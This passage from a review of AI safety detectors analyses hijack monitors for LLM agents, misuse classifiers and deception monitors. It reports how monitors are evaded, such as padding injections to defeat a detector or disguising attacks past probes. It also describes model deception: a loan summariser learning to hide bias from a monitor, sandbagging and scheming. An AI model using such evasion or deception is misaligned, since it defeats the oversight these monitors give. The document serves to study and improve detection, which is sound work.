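Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor that needs no training. It is part of the security toolkit that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe in *LlamaFirewall*. At each step, AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to judge, from the original request and a record of what the agent has done, whether the newest action serves some aim other than the user's. Under the released rule, one flagged step flags the whole session. They ran the prompt on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude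 Sonnet 5.5.

| Detector, on AgentDrift | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Text model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

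The combined model has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at 2% prevalence it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1% prevalence, below the range that Abbasi and colleagues mainly studied, its precision would be 0.4%.

The combined model flags 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Ordinary sessions make up 73% of the benign pool and hard negatives 27%, so the overall false-alarm rate, a weighted average of the two, is 19.2%. At 2% prevalence, precision would be 11.7% if every benign session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. Replacing the actual pool with only hard negatives lowers precision about as much as halving the prevalence.

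The combined model has no information about who receives a payment or an email, so it has little basis for distinguishing a legitimate transfer from a theft. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's own simple baseline checks whether recipients belong to the user's company. It flagged ordinary benign sessions and hard negatives at similar rates, 10.5% and 11.6%, but missed 45% of the attacks. So a hard negative is hard only for detectors that rely on the feature it shares with a target, and a set of hard negatives built against one detector may be easy for another.

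### Unfamiliar tools

Agents gain new tools over time, and a detector may rely too heavily on what it learned about the old ones. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained a detector on basic facts about each call, such as the tool's name. Its AUROC was 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, and 0.640 when the test tasks were new. Because different tasks use different tools, the detector could do well on familiar tasks by recognising them.

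Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of new tools. They define tool coverage as the share of test calls whose tool appears in the benign training sessions, and lowered it by hiding tool names at random. Of the three models that don't read the sessions' text, the sequence model ranked sessions best at full coverage, scoring 0.936, followed by the combined model at 0.879 and the behaviour model at 0.830. At zero coverage the order reversed. The sequence model fell to 0.674 and the combined model to 0.787, while the behaviour model, which has no feature for any particular tool, stayed at 0.830. The behaviour model already matched the combined model at 48% coverage. A developer who chose among these three by test score would therefore have chosen the worst one for an agent whose tools were all new.

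False alarms rose too. At zero coverage, the combined model flagged 66% of benign sessions, up from 19%, and the sequence model flagged 74%, up from 4.5%.

Both models failed on inputs unlike any in their training data. If the combined model knows none of the tools in a session, all its tool counts are zero, which never happened in training, and these zeros add a constant to the score. In tests that held out a whole domain, such as email, with all its tools, this constant multiplied the model's odds of an attack by between five and seven in every session. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of sessions, but it pushes benign ones over the threshold. The ranking also got worse, because only the behavioural features still distinguished sessions, and the model had learned their weights in combination with the tool counts. The sequence model represents every unfamiliar tool with one "unknown"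 vector, and since no training session contained an unknown tool, training never gave that vector a useful value.

Replacing a fifth of the tool names in the sequence model's training data with "unknown" removed the reversal and kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. AUROC at full coverage was 0.943, no lower than without the change.

Thresholds can fail even when a detector has no untrained inputs. The embedding model processes a new tool's name like any other text, and it still ranked sessions well in domains it hadn't seen, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the five domains, and its recall fell from 80% to 35% and 62% in the other two. In the first three domains, the scores of benign sessions had all risen. If every score in a domain moves by a similar amount, the ranking stays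 the same, but a fixed threshold falls at a different point in it. Fomin found the same problem with prompts, where the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

### From one benchmark to another

None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520. The combined model flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them. The same designs reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, which shows that the task was learnable.

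The text model had scored almost perfectly on AgentDrift because each category of session came from its own template. The word "2026" occurs in 74% of the ordinary benign training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack strings occur in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no benign session, so simply searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. The same strings occur in 94.7% of the sessions in which the attack failed, so the search detects attempted attacks whether or not they succeed.

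The behaviour model depended heavily on the length of the tools' outputs. Hijacked sessions tend to have shorter outputs in AgentDrift but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo. An attacker can also change the length, because the planted text is part of the output. Adding 1,200 characters to each injection cut the combined model's recall from 77% to 3%, though Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

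AUROC can change with the choice of benign cases, even though it doesn't depend on prevalence. Adding AgentDojo's 4,987 failed attacks to its benign pool raised the combined model's AUROC there from 0.473 to 0.626. The AUROC rose because the model gave the many failed attacks lower scores than ordinary benign sessions, not because it had become better at telling hijacked sessions from ordinary ones.

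Fomin's experiment with prompts shows how a benchmark that mixes datasets can hide a probe's poor transfer to new ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets, but 0.912 when he tested it on each dataset after training it on the other 17. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

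AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. Its input includes the agent's actions but not what the tools return, so it can't learn from templates or planted strings. Abbasi and colleagues think its question about the user's goals may better capture what a hijack is, though their experiment couldn't establish this. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores.

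But the false-positive rate did not transfer. The table compares the results with a figure from Meta's private data, reported in *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's work.

| Benign sessions | Language model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's private data | not stated | 83% | 2.5% | 40% (calculated) |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
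| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Recall hardly varies, but the false-positive rate varies more than twelvefold. Claude was the better choice on AgentDojo and the worse one on AgentDrift. Its measured precision on AgentDojo was 32%, but the true value could be anywhere from 20% to 59% because there were only 392 benign sessions.

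Part of the trouble probably comes from flagging a whole session when any one step is flagged. AgentDrift's benign sessions average about 5.4 steps, so if errors were independent, wrongly flagging 4.5% of steps would flag 22% of sessions.

### Limits of the study and its checklist

The reversal of rankings may be less common than these results suggest. AgentDrift is synthetic, and no tool appears in more than one of its domains, so holding out a domain is an extreme test. A similar test on AgentDojo didn't reproduce the reversal consistently. The transfer experiment covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and the two differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so it can't show which difference matters. No attacker adapted to the detectors, and real attackers might make recall much lower. The researchers knew the rough outcome of most analyses before they wrote their final plans,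 but they registered their predictions for the AlignmentCheck tests in advance.

They draw seven recommendations from the results:

1. Report AUROC together with prevalence-adjusted average precision and the precision at a fixed threshold, at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
2. State which benign cases lie behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each pattern of attack.
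3. Report tool coverage for every test, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Fix thresholds without using test data and show how they hold up on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple text-based detector to show how far wording alone separates the classes, and vary any clue that an attacker controls.
6. Alongside any test on a new benchmark, train and test the same kind of detector within that benchmark, and say how failed attacks count.
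7. Put released monitors through the same tests, using their released decision rule at a stated prevalence.

If the test set already labels the kinds of benign cases, researchers can report a false-positive rate for each kind without a new experiment. Readers can then weight these rates by how common each kind is in their own traffic.

An operator can also measure the overall false-positive rate directly. If at most 0.1% of sessions are hijacked, the flag rate on live traffic is within 0.1 percentage points of the false-positive rate. The operator can then raise the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable, but this may greatly reduce recall. Abbasi and colleagues tested this approach with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, choosing the threshold that restored the original alert rate. The combined model's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to an average of 22–31%. The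 sequence model caught only 12–27% of attacks at the new threshold when 2% of sessions were hijacked.

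## Misuse classifiers on live traffic

A misuse classifier flags users' attempts to get harmful help from a model. AI companies run these classifiers on real conversations, so misuse classifiers are among the few AI safety detectors with published figures from live traffic. The usual figure is a refusal rate, the share of exchanges the classifier blocks.

### How a misuse classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design Anthropic developed for its Claude models. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the model's answer as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Both classifiers are language models with extra training for this task.

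The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and what to restrict. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring certain chemicals. A language model with no safety training writes requests for every category, then both harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and turning them into jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. It also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors, but no real user traffic. The benign training examples are therefore a guess at what users will ask, and Anthropic has to set the classifier's threshold to correct for errors in that guess.

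Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single questions. These limits count every WildChat refusal as a mistake, which is nearly right if almost all of those users were harmless.

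### Anthropic's two generations

The best-known results for the 2025 system come from two versions of it. Red-teamers paid by Anthropic spent over 3,000 hours looking for jailbreaks in a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but only automated tests measured its resistance to attack. In those tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the classifiers' training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

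The 0.38 points come from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so they represent about 19 extra refusals. Because that count is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.59 points, or 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations. The 0.38-point figure also applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods refused about 1.74% of traffic.

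*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation. Its main change is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. In the final version, a probe on the model's own activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic tested this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without normally acting on it, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

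The table shows the refusal rates of four systems and the number of serious jailbreaks that red-teamers found in each. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks found | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
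| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, in the first row, refused 0.073% of live traffic. Their final system refused 0.05%, about a third less, and the two systems in between refused even less than that. They compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 instead, which suggests a drop of nearly eightfold. The systems also guarded different models at different times, so some of these differences may come from the traffic.

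The improvement in robustness is also uncertain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

The thresholds held up better on live traffic than those of the hijack detectors Abbasi and colleagues tested. Anthropic set the first two systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. WildChat consists of real conversations, which probably helped.

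### What a refusal rate leaves open

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million exchanges, but it doesn't reveal how many of the million were harmful. If recall is 90%, the possibilities include these:

| Harmful exchanges in a million | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 18% | 0.041% |
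| 400 | 360 | 140 | 72% | 0.014% |

The refusal rate limits the harm to ordinary users, since at most 500 benign exchanges in a million can be blocked whichever row is true. But whether to ban users whose exchanges were flagged depends on which row is true.

The 90% recall is also an assumption. If the classifier caught only half of 400 harmful exchanges, precision would be 40%, and the refusal rate would still be 0.05%. The red-team results don't measure recall on live traffic, because they count successful strategies per thousand attempts by paid attackers.

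No provider appears to have published the share of a misuse classifier's live flags that proved harmful. Cunningham and colleagues report the flag rate, the cost and the red-team results, but not what reviewers found when they looked at the flags. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen flags, they would expect to find about two harmful exchanges in the first case and 72 in the last, so they could tell the two cases apart even if their judgements were fairly unreliable.

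### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic made its classifiers much broader with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival), according to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. When a classifier is triggered, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

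The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because it is a share of sessions rather than queries. If each session contained 20 queries and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would correspond to flagging about 0.26% of queries. That is still about five times the earlier rate, although Anthropic gave 5% only as an upper limit.

Many of these flags were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this a "safety margin". A jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier then tends to unlock a request in the margin rather than a dangerous one. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model. After outside researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique over 99% of the time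 but also flags more benign requests during routine coding.

A safety margin makes "false positive" ambiguous. Flagging a harmless request inside the margin is a mistake if the target is harm, but correct if the target is whatever the company decided to block. Anthropic has used the term both ways. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts flagged low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives, while the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, and mentions the margin separately. The same classifier, flagging the same requests, would have a lower false-positive rate under the second definition.

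Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide margin on biology, blocking almost all biology questions so that people could use the model for other things while the company refined the classifier. In August 2026, it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

The drop in flags gives a rare upper limit on the old classifier's precision. If the new classifier still catches every request that the old one caught and Anthropic wants to block, then the 85% of flags that disappeared were all on requests Anthropic was willing to allow, and at most 15% of the original flags were correct. Precision would have risen almost sevenfold, though from an unknown starting point. The limit is approximate because Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger"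 on harmful and dual-use research.

According to the system card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Claude model. The card's executive summary gives no figures for either comparison.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has published much more about its false alarms, though it measured them on test sets rather than live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reads activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already produces, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt. Google has since put probes based on this work into its products.

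The researchers tested the probes on four kinds of benign input:

- ordinary short prompts, which in the test set were all about coding
- short security questions that resemble attacks, selected and labelled by security experts
- synthetic conversations that look as if they might turn malicious but never do
- ordinary coding requests buried in published code, averaging over 900,000 tokens

The second and third sets consist of hard negatives. They are small, as the reported percentages imply only 149 questions and 61 conversations.

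Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They would therefore accept a rise of up to ten percentage points in the missed-attack rate to cut the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic by one point. Their reasons are that attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a hard negative is acceptable.

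The weights combine judgements about how rare attacks are and how bad it is to miss one. A ratio of ten to one would suit traffic in which one prompt in 11 was an attack if a miss were no worse than a false alarm, or about one in 10,000 if a miss were 1,000 times worse.

The next table shows results for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier. The first four numeric columns are false-positive rates, and the last two are the shares of attacks missed.

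| Classifier | Ordinary, short | Security questions | Benign conversations | Ordinary, long | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe with a learned weighted average | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
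| Probe taking the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The simpler designs failed on long inputs in opposite ways. A probe that averages over all tokens missed almost every long attack, because a harmful request of a few hundred tokens barely changes the average when there are 900,000 others. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a benign prompt 900,000 chances to contain a token that happens to score high, and one such probe flagged 82% of the long benign prompts. Neither failure could have been predicted from these probes' results on short prompts.

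The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. This smooths out isolated spikes without diluting a short harmful passage. The probe worked on long inputs even though it was trained only on short ones. Training another design on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Gemini 2.5 Flash raised fewer false alarms than the selected probe on ordinary prompts but more on security questions. The probe would therefore raise fewer overall if security questions made up more than about 5% of short benign prompts. This threshold is a rough estimate because it is based on only 149 security questions.

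At a prevalence of 0.1%, the selected probe's results on short prompts imply a precision of about 12%. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to a higher threshold. At that threshold, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts was 0.21% instead of 0.7%, which would raise precision to about 28%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. They raised the weight to 5 because they considered the misses far too frequent.

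All these figures are for attacks written with little effort to hide them. When another model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### Specialised filters and general models

A company that doesn't build its own classifier can buy or download a specialised filter, or prompt a general language model to judge each request. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared the two approaches using BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts, sorted into benign, borderline and harmful, and over 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. The general models received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

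The BELLS score is weighted 25% on recall for plain harmful prompts, 25% on recall for jailbreaks, and 50% on the share of plain benign prompts that the system does not flag. The last column below adds the precision each system would have on plain prompts if 0.1% of them were harmful. The headings of the two recall columns in the paper's main table appear to be swapped, judging by its results for separate kinds of harm, so the figures here use the corrected headings.

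| System | Recall, plain | Recall, jailbreaks | False-positive rate | BELLS score | Precision at 0.1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 | 10% |
| NeMo (filter) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 | 0.5% |
| Lakera (filter) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 | 0.7% |
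| LLM Guard (filter) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0% | 0.700 | unknown |

All six general models in the full comparison scored higher than all five filters. LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plain harmful requests, which suggests it had learned to recognize jailbreaks rather than harm. It still scored 0.70, because the scoring gives 0.5 to a system that never flags anything, for its perfect record on benign prompts.

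The ranking would change if targets were rare. DeepSeek V3 came fifth of the 11 systems by BELLS score but would have the highest precision of the five whose precision can be calculated here. The benchmark has only about 330 benign prompts, so DeepSeek V3's lead over GPT-4 could be due to chance, but the gap between either system and NeMo is much too large to be.

A year later, filters had caught up with general models on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers on new data. The filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Filters as a group were also about five times faster than general models.

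Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign prompts, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if 0.1% of prompts were harmful, its precision could be as low as 9%. Waibl and colleagues also did not test real traffic, and they excluded borderline prompts, which presumably cause many of the mistakes there.

General models still did better on jailbreaks. On benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful requests in that style but also flagged 81.9% of the benign ones.

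These rates overstate the problem for live traffic, because few people phrase an innocent question like a jailbreak. If one benign prompt in 1,000 were phrased that way, Lakera Guard's mistakes on those prompts would add 0.08 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate, which is still more than the entire refusal rate of Anthropic's final system.

Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the benign jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 25.6% for its predecessor, and had almost the same recall. GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of 12.5%, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but its recall also fell from 90.5% to 86.4%, so the lower false-positive rate may only reflect a higher threshold for flagging any prompt.

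Prompt injection was an exception. The specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harmful content rather than injected instructions, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Synthetic test data can also favour particular systems. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from Mistral caught about 97% of harmful prompts, far more than any other system. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After an unrelated model paraphrased them, the small model's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

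## Monitors for deception and scheming

A reviewer can usually tell whether a request flagged by a misuse classifier was harmful by reading it. Flags for deception are harder to check because a false answer is deceptive only if the model knows it is false and intends to mislead, and the transcript may not show either.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines *strategic deception* as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that is simply mistaken isn't deceptive in this sense. A model is *scheming* when it uses strategic deception to get around developers' safety tests and controls. It might hide a dangerous ability during testing (sandbagging), or behave well until its release and badly afterwards.

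### Transcripts and activations

The two main detectors for deception are monitors and probes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that a monitor may review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, often gives a monitor much more information. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests across 24 environments in which monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions.

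A probe reads the model's internal activations instead, so it might catch deception that leaves no trace in the text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) uses a common training method. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then feed it a short factual statement as if the model had written it. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

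### Why certain labels are hard to get

Measuring a monitor's recall requires transcripts known to be deceptive, and measuring its false-positive rate requires ones known to be honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such transcripts for strategic deception.

Much deceptive behaviour involves no strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Behaviour alone may not distinguish strategic from non-strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical.

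The same doubt applies to a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they would want further experiments before labelling the case.

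Role-play creates another ambiguity. Researchers have found it hard to make a model deceive anyone in its usual role as an assistant, so they often place it in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret-service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though the model may not have intended to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the suspicion.

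In another case, a user asked a multiple-choice biology question and promised to build a weapon if the model chose the right letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to confess in the next sentence, unless it wasn't capable enough to avoid doing so. The dataset's creators have since made its prompts less heavy-handed.

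A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and count a contradiction in another as a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing nearly always ended a MASK persona. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was honest, even if it contradicted what Gemini said in another conversation.

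All three difficulties come from having to infer beliefs from behaviour. This is easier with animals, because an observer can assume they want food or safety. Nobody knows with similar confidence what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does little except write, so there is little other behaviour that could reveal a belief it denies in writing.

### Five ways around the problem

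A simpler target would be any statement the model believes to be false. Examples are easier to produce, and most deception involves such statements at some point. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood. The detector would also miss deception that uses only carefully chosen truths.

Labels can also come from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But any deception the model doesn't write down is then labeled honest. Reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example in which medical questions included the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In its reasoning, the model treated the guess with caution and didn't visibly cite it as evidence, yet it became more likely to choose that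 diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is also becoming less informative about what frontier models do.

Researchers can also train a model to lie, or train it on invented documents to make it believe a chosen falsehood. Training a model to lie may produce only a reflex. Training on invented documents sometimes fails to create the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers must check that it worked. They would normally check by questioning the model, but this no longer works if they have also trained it to hide the belief.

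Studying agents as they carry out tasks offers better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues consider this one of the more promising directions. But real episodes usually have several possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

Finally, Smith and colleagues don't deny that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. They argue that nobody can test this without genuine examples of strategic lies, and that a developer would want such a test before doing anything as costly as pausing a deployment because of the detector's output.

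The argument applies most strongly to scheming. Narrower targets, such as false reports, can be much easier to label. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and the log shows that it didn't, the report is false whatever the agent believed. A monitor for false reports is useful, but its recall on them may be weak evidence of its recall on a model that plans its deception.

### What doubtful labels do to recall and precision

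Suppose that only a share *a* of the transcripts labelled deceptive are strategic deception and the rest are role-play. If the detector flags a share *r* of the strategic cases and *s* of the role-play, then

$$\text{measured recall} = a\,r + (1-a)\,s$$

If *a* is 30%, a measured recall of 84% is compatible with any true recall from 47% to 100%. If *a* is 10%, the true recall could be zero even with the same measured recall.

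Precision changes too, because flags on role-play count as correct in the test but as false alarms in use. In a hypothetical test, a detector flags 420 of 500 transcripts labelled deceptive and 10 of 500 labelled honest. Both rows of the table cover these 430 flags, but the second assumes that 350 of the "deceptive" transcripts were role-play and that the detector flagged all of them.

| What counts as a target | Targets | Correct flags | Recall | Precision |
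|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything labelled deceptive | 500 | 420 | 84% | 98% |
| Strategic deception only | 150 | 70 | 47% | 16% |

Errors among the honest labels, by contrast, make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose that 1% of the transcripts labelled honest contain deception that the labellers missed, and that the detector catches 90% of it. If the detector's real false-positive rate is 0.1%, its measured rate will be about 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, its precision would appear to be 8% when it was really 47%.

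Reviewing flags from live traffic has the same problem. A reviewer who looks for a stated intention to deceive will reject correct flags on unstated deception, and will never see the cases the monitor missed. So when the labels are doubtful, extra test cases narrow the margin of error without making the estimate more accurate.

### OpenAI's deception monitor for GPT-5

OpenAI has run a deception monitor on conversations representative of real use. The monitor reads the chain of thought and looks for answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, which is a broader target than strategic deception. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

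It is tempting to conclude that 81% of the live flags were correct. That depends on the mix of the internal set, which the card does not give. If a share π₀ of that set was deceptive, then a recall of *r* and a precision of *p* imply a false-positive rate of

$$f = \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0} \times \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

The second fraction is 0.197 for this monitor, so its false-positive rate was about 20% if half the set was deceptive. At that rate, it would have flagged about 20% of live traffic even if no response had been deceptive, but it flagged 2.1%.

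The next table works out what follows if both recall and the false-positive rate carried over to live traffic unchanged.

| Deceptive share of the internal set | Implied false-positive rate | Precision of GPT-5's live flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% | ruled out by the flag rate |
| 20% | 4.9% | ruled out by the flag rate |
| 5% | 1.0% | 51% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 91% |

On this assumption, at most about 10% of the internal set was deceptive, and the 81% figure is right only if about 2% was. It seems more likely that deceptive conversations were more common in the internal set and that its honest conversations were harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the false-positive rate fell in live use. The live precision could then be higher or lower than 81%, and only a review of live flags would show which.

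Many of the correct flags may also concern minor matters. In one category, GPT-5 appeared more deceptive than o3 because it left out citations its instructions required, although in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

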